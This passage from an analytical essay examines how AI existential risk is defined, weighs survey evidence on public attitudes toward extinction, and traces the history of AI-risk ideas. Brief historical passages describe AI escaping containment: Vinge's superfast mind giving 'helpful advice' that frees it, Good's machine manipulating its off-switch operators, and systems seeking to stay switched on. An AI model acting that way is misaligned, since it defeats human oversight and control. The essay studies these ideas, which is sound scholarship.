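However, the warning about AI can be stated without the term "existential risk". "There is more than a 10% chance that no human being will be alive in ten years" is a claim about probability, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants. This wording leaves out the judgment that extinction would be bad, but most listeners already share it.

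Measuring risk involves a more controversial judgement. Many analysts multiply the number of deaths by their probability. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* quotes an example from nuclear power, in which the worst meltdown that analysts normally considered would kill 50,000 people and had a probability of 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) per reactor per year. That comes to 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year, about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents, so by this measure the worst case hardly matters. Someone who thinks it worse to lose a whole town at once than to lose the same number of people in scattered accidents will reject the measure without disputing the death toll or the probability.

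The same choice arises with extinction. A 1% chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, as many as a disaster certain to kill 80 million. Some people would think the 1% chance of extinction far worse, while others would give priority to preventing the certain deaths. Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, concludes that risk involves both facts and values. He rejects as oversimplified both the view that risk is a purely physical quantity and the view that it is a social construction independent of physical facts.

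### Setting the alarm

Numbers make Rudner's argument about inductive risk more exact. Suppose engineers monitoring a dam put the chance that it will burst tonight at 2%. If the town below evacuates and the dam holds, the false alarm costs £1 million. If everyone stays and the dam bursts, the miss costs £999 million, including some agreed sum for each life. The expected cost of staying is 2% of £999 million, or about £20 million. The expected cost of a false alarm if the town evacuates is 98% of £1 million, or £980,000, so the town should evacuate.

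Now suppose that the same dam stands above farmland, where a miss would cost only £4 million. Staying has an expected cost of £80,000, so it is better not to sound the alarm. In general, and assuming that a justified alarm prevents the damage, the alarm should sound when

p > F / (F + M)

Here p is the probability of disaster, F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. The threshold is 0.1% for the town and 20% for the farmland. The engineers' estimate is 2% in both cases, but whether they should call the dam "unsafe" depends on what lies below it and on how much a life is worth compared with a night in a school gymnasium. Douglas would add that the engineers may already have made similar judgments in reaching that estimate, for instance when they decided whether to discard an odd sensor reading.

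Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applies this reasoning to AI. He quotes Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms, which accept many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks warnings of human extinction should be treated like possible heart attacks. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so people who want to set the warnings aside carry a much heavier burden of proof than those who raise them.

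Price takes a rough figure from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or around one per 10 million flights. He suggests this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatened the species. He does not specify whether the limit applies to a year, a single system or the whole technology, which makes an enormous difference. Even a risk of one in 10 million would mean 800 expected deaths among eight billion people.

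One objection is that if tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can block anything by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price grants that this is reasonable in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. His reply depends on the quality of those estimates, but it does show that the case for taking the warnings seriously need not rest on a minute chance of an infinite loss.

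Evidence that is strong enough to make a danger worth taking seriously may still be too weak to justify every response to it. Funding research costs little if the alarm turns out to be false. Halting an industry, or giving a government emergency powers over it, could do a lot of harm, so there is a stronger case for demanding the high standard of proof used in criminal courts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, but concludes that this is enough to justify continued monitoring, partly because better measurement reduces the danger of both overreaction and inaction. A reader could accept both findings and still oppose a moratorium.

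Even if the definition leaves out the contested values, they can still affect how likely the danger must be to justify acting. Suppose that acting on a false warning about AI would do as much harm as a million deaths, perhaps by delaying medicines. If ignoring a true warning would kill the eight billion people now alive, acting is justified when the probability of catastrophe is above about one in 8,000. If it would also prevent the 10¹⁶ future lives in Matheney's low estimate, the threshold falls to one in 10 billion. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is far above both, so on these assumptions a longtermist and someone who cares only about the living should respond in the same way. Counting future lives would change the decision only if the danger were much less likely, for example one in a million.

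### Who counts as human

An extinction-only definition must still specify who has to die out. The Act does not define "human", and *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) explains why a definition might be necessary. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least our moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. If a superintelligence that killed everyone qualified as such a descendant, Torres would compare the event to genocide rather than omnicide, since "humanity" in this broad sense would survive. So two people may both want to prevent human extinction while one hopes to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it.

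The narrow, biological meaning has the opposite problem: under it, a peaceful transformation that the people involved wanted can count as extinction. A participant in *unpicking extinction*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that if everyone gradually changed into something else, the species would be extinct in a taxonomist's sense, but sees nothing obviously bad in that. The same person thinks that murder by an enhanced minority would be terrible, and could not regard the murderers as worthy successors, yet under the broad meaning such a massacre may not count as extinction.

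The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed in 2024 that if human extinction were imminent and irreversible, creating silicon-based successors that carried on some of what is valuable in human beings would be better than doing nothing. Torres called this "digital eugenics". Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, replies that the proposal favours neither extinction nor replacement, and applies only once humanity is doomed. This is a fair defence, since writing a will does not show that someone wants to die. But the proposal does assume that human value can outlast human beings, which people who care about *Homo sapiens* in particular may deny. It also makes more sense for an approaching asteroid than for a hostile superintelligence, because people who could protect their successors from such a machine could probably protect themselves.

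### Does "alignment" mean utopia?

Torres finds the same hidden ambition in the word "alignment". Torres starts from the premise that solving the alignment problem means ensuring that superintelligence does not cause an existential catastrophe, which Torres takes to mean any failure to reach a cosmic posthuman utopia. If so, an aligned superintelligence would be one that brings about the utopia, and any other would be misaligned. Torres limits the charge to AI safety "as traditionally conceived", and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to establish the field, on a "glorious transhumanist future" as evidence of what its founders wanted.

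The quotation shows what Yudkowsky hoped for, but the argument about the word does not work. Torres's definition of existential catastrophe is broader than Bostrom's. Under Bostrom's, a surviving civilisation must lose its potential permanently and drastically, so merely falling short of a cosmic utopia does not count. Even if Torres's definition were right, an AI could avoid causing a catastrophe without delivering utopia, for example by reliably doing people's accounts and leaving the future of the galaxy to them.

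Current definitions often assume much less about what is valuable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole. In one of its examples, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Recognizing this failure doesn't require a view about posthumans. Price similarly describes the alignment problem as the worry that an AI might find unintended ways of achieving its assigned goals, with disastrous consequences. Stix and colleagues identify the report's account of loss of control as one of the two based on the broadest consultation, so its vocabulary is unlikely to be peculiar to a small ideological group.

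Definitions in reports don't show what researchers hope for. A researcher may want a transhumanist future and still spend every working day trying to stop a model from deceiving its users. The modest sense of alignment also leaves open the moral question of whose wishes a system should follow, because developers, users and society often want different things. A system that helps its owner mislead voters is aligned with the owner but not with the public.

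### A definition that most moral views can share

Torres's 2025 article also offers a way to test how widely people could accept a definition. It distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people disappear, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, much like dying and being dead. On "equivalence views", extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is. On "further-loss views", it is also bad because something valuable is missing afterwards, such as future happiness, art or science. On "pro-extinctionist" views, a world without people would be better than one with them.

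Suppose a superintelligence persuaded everyone, by honest argument, not to have children, and the last human died peacefully 120 years later. An equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in this. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who took a further-loss view, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A pro-extinctionist would welcome it. A definition that calls every extinction a catastrophe therefore depends on a disputed value judgment, even if it contains no evaluative word.

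If the superintelligence killed everyone in a week, nearly all of them would condemn it. Even the pro-extinctionist philosopher David Benatar accepts extinction only if it comes about because people choose not to reproduce. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for exterminating humanity with engineered pathogens. Someone who agrees with Epicurus that death does not harm the dead might also see no harm in an instantaneous and painless end. Those who condemned the killing would still disagree about how bad it was. Derek Parfit thought that going from 99% of people dying to everyone dying was far worse than going from peace to 99% dying, while Torres thinks extinction differs from other mass deaths only in degree.

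Torres's position is good evidence for this common ground. Torres rejects the posthuman vision, doubts that superintelligence will kill everyone, and holds a qualified equivalence view, but still thinks that the suffering and early deaths alone give us very strong reasons to prevent such a catastrophe. Vilaça complains that the article's claim of a "consensus view" rests on few references, and a list of philosophers cannot establish what most people believe. But it does show that the judgement does not depend on transhumanism, total utilitarianism or longtermism.

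The most widely acceptable definition is therefore close to Critch and Tsimerman's: an event that kills all or nearly all living people against their will. It is neutral between most moral views, because people who hold them can use it without first agreeing on what the future is for or who should inherit it. But it is not value-free, since it singles out involuntary death from everything else that might go wrong. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, argues similarly that value judgements enter every description of a risk, but that this is no reason to give up objectivity as an ideal.

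Such a definition leaves out the permanent dictatorship, which most people would also want to prevent. Adding "or permanently condemns most people to misery" would cover it, and nearly as many people would still accept the definition. People would find it much harder to agree on a clause for the world in which kindly machines govern and nobody can switch them off, because people who all want to stay alive may still want quite different things from that world.

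## How widely are those values, and the worry itself, shared?

Cremer and Kemp find transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism behind the standard definitions, and in *Democratising Risk* they call this combination a fringe position. They cite two surveys in support. In one, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right. Total utilitarianism is one variety of it, so its share should be smaller still. In the other, a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 members who replied were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

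The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It matches the 2009 PhilPapers survey, in which 25.9% of philosophers favoured deontology, which judges acts by duties and rights, and 18.2% favoured virtue ethics. No theory came near a majority, so every moral theory is unrepresentative by this measure. A philosopher can also accept that it is good for more happy people to exist, the part of total utilitarianism that matters most here, and reject the rest.

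The second figure covers only people who joined an association, so it can't be used to estimate how common their views are among people outside it. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how much of the wider population would accept transhumanist premises.

Cremer and Kemp also accept that an unpopular moral view may be correct. But they think it is risky and undemocratic to let one small group's moral theory guide decisions about everyone's future while nobody knows which theory is right. Every field attracts enthusiasts whose views on its subject differ from the public's, but this matters more in existential risk research because its researchers advise governments on what would count as the ruin of humanity. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to find out what the public thinks about extinction, and psychologists have begun to do so.

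### Is the death of everyone uniquely bad?

The central experiments, reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), adapted Parfit's comparison between the death of nearly everyone and the death of everyone. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, the one from no deaths to 80% or the one from 80% to 100%. The first step kills four times as many people, so anyone who chooses the second, which ends the species, finds extinction "uniquely bad", in the researchers' phrase.

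In the main study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British adults to five versions of the question. One was plain. In two others, they tried to weaken the influence of the immediate deaths, either by replacing humans with zebras or by having the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them. In the fourth, they reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the "utopia" version, they said that survivors would recover and humanity would then live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. They repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

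The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

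The results from the plain version support Cremer and Kemp. About four in five members of the public disagreed with Parfit, while nearly all of those working on existential risk agreed with him. But only 28 people in the latter group answered the key question in this version, and the researchers had recruited that group partly through the Effective Altruism Newsletter.

In the utopia version, where participants are told that the future will be wonderful, most ordinary people give the same answer as the specialists. They may share more of the specialists' values than the plain version suggests and differ mainly in what they expect. In a separate study of 183 Americans, participants on average expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better one thought extinction worse. The utopia version does not involve transhumanism, since its happy people could be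 ordinary humans. Participants also did not have to give anything up for that future, so their answers do not show that they would put it ahead of people alive now.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree that extinction is uniquely bad if they thought harder about it. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree. This is weak support, because doing well on a test made up of trick questions does not make someone right about ethics. The researchers' own account of the work, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), concludes more cautiously that lay views on how bad extinction would be may be "relatively unstable". Adding a single paragraph doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad, so neither side can safely say that the public agrees with it.

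### The value of future people

Total utilitarianism implies that each new happy life makes the world better. Many philosophers find this odd. Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested whether the public is neutral too in *Population ethical intuitions*. In one of their nine experiments, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, then rated how adding one more person would change it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. On average, participants thought the extra happy person made the world better, which is closer to total utilitarianism than to Narveson's view.

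When Caviola and colleagues told participants that happiness and suffering were equally intense, they still thought that about 62% of a population had to be happy for its existence to be good overall, whereas a total utilitarian would require only a bare majority. Participants also cared so much about average happiness that they approved of adding suffering people to an even more miserable world because this raised the average. Hardly any moral philosopher would accept that. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a 2017 survey that asked 14,866 people what a future civilisation should aim for. About a third ranked minimising suffering first, making it the most popular answer. The Center campaigns for that aim, but the result is consistent with Caviola and colleagues' 62% finding.

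Concern for future generations is much more common than belief in any of these theories. *Responsibility to future generations* reports surveys in 34 countries in which people cared about later generations even if the present one had to make some sacrifice, with almost no difference between left and right. This concern does not imply strong longtermism, which roughly requires believing that the next billion years matter more than this century. A grandmother can want a stable climate for her grandchildren without believing that. Some psychologists would still count such concern as support for longtermism. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*, for example, treats longtermism as nearly synonymous with strong concern for future generations.

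### A priority, but not the first

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence on strong longtermism in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In their two American surveys and one Chinese survey, 66% to 70% of participants said that extinction within about a century would be bad, fewer than 10% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%.

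Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority", and 63% agreed. But when they asked another 251 to rank it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The first result shows that people readily endorse a priority when they don't have to weigh it against others.

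They also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. Someone who counted 10⁵⁸ future lives would give a tiny figure, and even someone who counted only the eight billion people now alive might give one much lower than these medians.

Two experiments tried to shift these priorities. In the first, half of 1,000 Americans began by considering a threat to a city of a million people, which made the scale of extinction more obvious. Their median threshold was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group, but they gave extinction no higher priority against healthcare or schools. In the second, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by stakes. The training did not change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the risk to 5%,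 compared with 12% in the control group, which the researchers had not expected.

These results count against the idea that the public would adopt strong longtermism if someone explained the arithmetic. A preference for people already alive might explain the ranking, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not examine it closely. The evidence is also limited. Lucius Caviola is an author of all three sets of experiments, most participants were British or American volunteers recruited online, and Coleman and colleagues did not repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%.

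### Reasons that do not depend on utopia

Coleman and colleagues gave participants a list of reasons extinction might be bad. The most popular were that all human progress would be lost, that we would fail in a duty to protect future generations, and that the dying would suffer. Philosophers who reject total utilitarianism have developed similar reasons.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns is a contractualist, which means she judges an act by whether we could justify it to each person it affects. On her view, causing extinction can be wrong because of the pain and early death of those alive, and their distress at knowing that nobody will come after them. The loss of future lives does not make it wrong, because people who never exist have no complaint. Like the equivalence theorists above, she would see no wrong in a freely chosen end to childbearing, but if an AI killed eight billion people, each would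 have about as strong a complaint as anyone can have.

Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a language or an animal species might be, and that the right response to such a thing is to preserve it. Someone who loves the Welsh language wants it to survive but need not want as many speakers as possible. Frick's argument therefore gives us a reason to prevent extinction but not to fill the galaxy, and it would be as strong for 10¹⁶ future lives as for 10⁵⁸. Critics can ask why the species has this value apart from the value of its members, and someone who sees humanity mainly as a menace to other animals may deny that it does.

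Samuel Scheffler starts from what people care about now. He asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after we die. He predicts that many projects would then seem pointless, such as looking for a cure for cancer or reforming a country's institutions, because their value depends on people who come later. He predicts much the same for a world in which everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early. If he is right, even quite selfish people have a stake in humanity's survival. His prediction is about psychology and might be wrong for many activities, since a good dinner or a friendship does not obviously depend on future generations. It also supports concern about the next few generations better than concern about the next billion years.

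Religious believers have other reasons. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, starts from the belief that God created humans in his image and called them to "till" and "keep" the earth. On that view, humanity has no right to end its own existence. Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025) reports that the note also links autonomous weapons to an "existential risk" to humanity and says this danger demands serious attention.

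*Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's (2026) encyclical on AI, treats transhumanism and posthumanism as "underlying narratives" of the technology and contrasts them with an authentic way of being "more than human", through grace. *Pope Leo calls for vigilant approach to artificial intelligence* (Cakirtekin, 2026) quotes him as saying that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". Bostrom wanted to keep open the possibility that it would be. The two men want almost opposite futures, but both could oppose building a machine that might kill everyone.

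The encyclical is better evidence of a religious reason for caution than of a religious forecast of extinction. OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'* lists unemployment, education, economic disparities and warfare among its subjects, which all concern living people rather than the end of the species. It also quotes the pope's view that adopting AI more slowly can be "responsible care for the human family". Faith can also make the danger seem smaller. Someone who is certain that God would not let the species end by accident has less reason to fear extinction from AI, and Coleman and colleagues note that many apocalyptic traditions describe temporary upheavals.

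### Who is worried about AI?

People well outside the movements that Cremer and Kemp describe signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety released in 2023. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had made their careers in machine learning. Another, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, had published a book against human enhancement twenty years earlier, so he almost certainly did not want a posthuman future.

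The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 was signed by an even odder group, including Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Bannon is a loud opponent of transhumanism. But the statement mentioned extinction only at the end of a list of worries that included unemployment and lost freedom, so we can't tell from the signatures which worry led each person to sign.

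Polls have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement, published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside it. About 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. People could give this answer because they feared for their jobs, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) suggests that many would. It tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. But a person may believe that AI could end humanity and still be more easily moved to act by concern for their job or children.

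AI researchers are worried too, though less than the insiders Axios quoted. In a survey of 2,778 published researchers in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5% for the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 5% is therefore not an estimate for extinction alone. The mean was higher, about 14% on one version of the question, because a minority gave very large figures. In a survey of 111 AI experts published in 2025, Severin Field found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

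### How much of the agreement is borrowed?

People largely agree that extinction would be bad independently of Bostrom and his readers. Catholics, contractualists and respondents to online surveys in China reached that view without relying on *Astronomical Waste*. It is less clear that people who think AI might cause extinction reached their view independently. If a hundred people accept a forecast because they read the same book, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate investigations that reached the same conclusion.

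Many people were already uneasy about AI before the recent warnings. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 69.2% of Americans surveyed in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, agreed that robots or AIs may be harmful to future generations. Very few of them had probably read philosophical papers about superintelligence, though many had probably seen films such as *The Terminator*. The statement is also easy to agree with, because "may be harmful" could refer to anything from lost jobs to extinction.

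Specific estimates seem to depend more on exposure to particular arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll at a Harvard lecture by the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after this single lecture, the mean estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who choose to attend such a lecture are not typical, and most of their concern predated it.

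Field's survey supports the same conclusion. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may be good ones that persuade people who study them, or people who are already frightened may seek them out while sceptics see no reason to. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations.

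The institutions overlap as well. The 2021 version of *Democratising Risk* reports that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given over $14 million to Bostrom's institute and about $196 million in all for work on potential risks from AI. Reports from two institutes that share a funder are not fully independent opinions, though a shared funder does not make researchers repeat one another. Even the Vatican's view is less independent than it looks. *Antiqua et Nova* credits the worry about "existential risk" to AI researchers. Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power* reports that the pope presented his encyclical alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

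Hinton and Bengio are the most promising candidates for independent witnesses, since they know the technology at first hand and did not need the movements' money or approval. Both became publicly alarmed in 2023, after language models had improved faster than they expected. They saw that improvement for themselves, but the conclusion that AI could cause human extinction also depends on arguments about what goals such systems would have and whether people could stop them. Other writers had been developing those arguments for decades.

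## Where did the idea of existential risk from AI come from?

The fear that machines might escape human control is much older than the term "existential risk". A Victorian satirist, several computer pioneers and the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons had worked out much of today's argument before 1990. Over the next two decades, transhumanists named the risk, defined it more broadly and founded the first institutes devoted to it.

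### Machines out of control

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, argued in a local newspaper that machines were evolving much as animals had, and would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". He recommended destroying them all. Butler later turned the piece into a chapter of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and Darwin took offence, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. As History of Information's *In his Novel "Erewhon" Samuel Butler Describes Artificial Consciousness* explains, the Erewhonians think machines are dangerous and destroyed most of them in a revolution. *Erewhon* is a satire, so it is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant the warning.

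In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers grow in power and intelligence and kill everyone except one man. The play appears in *AI Risk & Opportunity* by lukeprog (2012), the screen name of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded. Muehlhauser concluded from his timeline of early arguments about AI risk that they had developed gradually as they passed from one person to another, rather than coming from a few great men.

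Turing brought Butler's idea into computer science in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He described how a schoolmaster might educate a simple machine using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. He thought such machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect them to take control in the way *Erewhon* describes. He did not say how they would do it or whether anyone would die. In another talk that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he said that even if we kept the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

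The mathematician Norbert Wiener described what is recognisably the alignment problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed out that a draughts program could already beat the person who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of training. Machines can also act faster than people can follow, so their owners may notice a mistake too late to intervene. And they carry out instructions literally, like the magic in old stories. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener feared that a machine trained on war games might similarly win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". The problem can arise even if the machine is no cleverer than people, as long as it is fast and has the wrong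 instructions.

In a paper usually dated to 1965, the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity (Good, 1966). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that this "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention we need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

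Good was hopeful then, and opened the paper by claiming that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine soon. In a 1998 autobiographical note, quoted in *The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023), he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He now believed that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Good had seen the danger much earlier, though. lukeprog quotes a 1959 paper in which Good wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he proposed an association to study the problem and explained why an off switch might not solve it. The machine could recommend older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs as its operators, and eventually replace them with robots.

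In 1970, Good also asked whether it would be so bad if unconscious machines carried on after humans died out. He gave that world a value of zero, and thought it preferable to the many human societies in which most people lived in misery. Comparisons between the worth of humanity and that of its mechanical successors therefore predate the organised transhumanist movement.

### Extinction in the nuclear age

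Until the nineteenth century, few people thought humans could go extinct from natural causes. Beard and Torres (2024) explain in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that scientists largely denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to vanished animals. Even then, until after the Second World War, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the eventual heat death of the universe.

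In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and scientists including Albert Einstein warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might "possibly put an end to the human race". Their manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear disarmament. Some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb had already founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, known for its Doomsday Clock. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model of "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail worldwide. Sagan thought human extinction was a real possibility.

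Some writers also asked what would be lost in human extinction beyond the lives of those killed. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell distinguished the killing of everyone alive from the cancellation of all future generations, which he called a second death. Sagan calculated that if humanity survived on Earth for another 10 million years, some 500 trillion people might yet live, so extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. In 1984, Parfit compared the death of nearly everyone with the death of everyone. He thought the second was far worse because future people would miss out on happiness and because what they might achieve in science, art and morality would be lost.

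By the mid-1980s, then, people were already citing the importance of future generations in arguments about extinction, without mentioning AI, posthumans or other galaxies. Bostrom acknowledged part of this history in 2002. He identified the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time were concerned that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He considered the later build-up of American and Soviet nuclear weapons a much greater risk.

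### The Extropians and Bostrom's paper

Transhumanist ideas have a long history, which includes early twentieth-century eugenics. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) begins with the desire to acquire new capacities, which Bostrom considers as old as the species. But transhumanists only formed a community in the late 1980s and 1990s, helped by the internet. One of the first groups was the Extropians, who took their name from "extropy", a word invented as the opposite of entropy.

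The Extropians' mailing list began in 1991. According to the LessWrong member lukeprog, it hosted hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Historians cannot easily check this, because subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private. The archive that another LessWrong member put online begins in 1996, so it is hard to establish who proposed what during the first five years.

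The Extropians had earlier ideas to build on. In the 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's definition and warned that such a machine would not remain a human tool. He also doubted that anyone could keep it locked up, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers could, within a few years, give them "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. The roboticist Hans Moravec had accepted in 1988 that intelligent machines would threaten our existence, but he wanted to build them anyway. He argued that a deadly virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and that a larger and more capable civilisation would have a better chance of surviving it.

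In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association and *The Journal of Transhumanism*. The *Journal History* of the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* describes the publication as open to subjects that many mainstream journals shun as too speculative or radical. It was later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which lists among its early contents a paper by Moravec on when computers would match the brain, a survey about freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, and a paper on daily life among planet-sized computers.

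Bostrom's paper on existential risks appeared in this journal in March 2002, when he was at Yale. Oxford's archive lists it as peer-reviewed, though Bostrom had co-founded the journal and been its first editor. The paper grew out of a talk at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned mainly with nanotechnology. The institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* reproduces a note in which Bostrom wondered whether the paper could become a white paper for the institute.

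Bostrom ranked the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by how likely he thought they were. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the shutdown of a computer simulation that we may be living in third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He offered the ranking as a starting point for discussion, but it shows that the category of existential risk did not begin simply as a way of talking about AI.

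### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

Yudkowsky was active on the Extropian mailing list before he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build superintelligence, which he wanted to do quickly. Beard and Torres place him among the "singularitarians", who believed that a sudden leap in machine intelligence was possible and desirable, and that people should help bring it about.

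In LessWrong essays written in 2008, Yudkowsky recalled that he had once assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what was right and then do it. If that were true, nobody would need to worry about its goals. He gradually abandoned this assumption. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) already treated good goals as something designers would have to build in, and he later came to believe this was far harder than he had first thought.

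For years the institute still hoped to develop a safe superintelligence before anyone else developed a dangerous one. In 2005, which Beard and Torres mistakenly give as the year of its founding, it moved to Silicon Valley and turned its attention more fully to the risks. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. A decade later Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, nearly the opposite of his original aim.

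Others had become alarmed without trying to build a superintelligence. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should stop developing technologies that were too dangerous and limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. This was a milder version of Butler's remedy. Transhumanists usually preferred to make the technologies safe, because the future they wanted depended on them.

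### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres date the start of existential risk studies as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide its development up to 2020 into transhumanist, longtermist and pluralist "waves". They do not treat these as separate schools, since many researchers have belonged to more than one wave and the later waves have not replaced the earlier ones.

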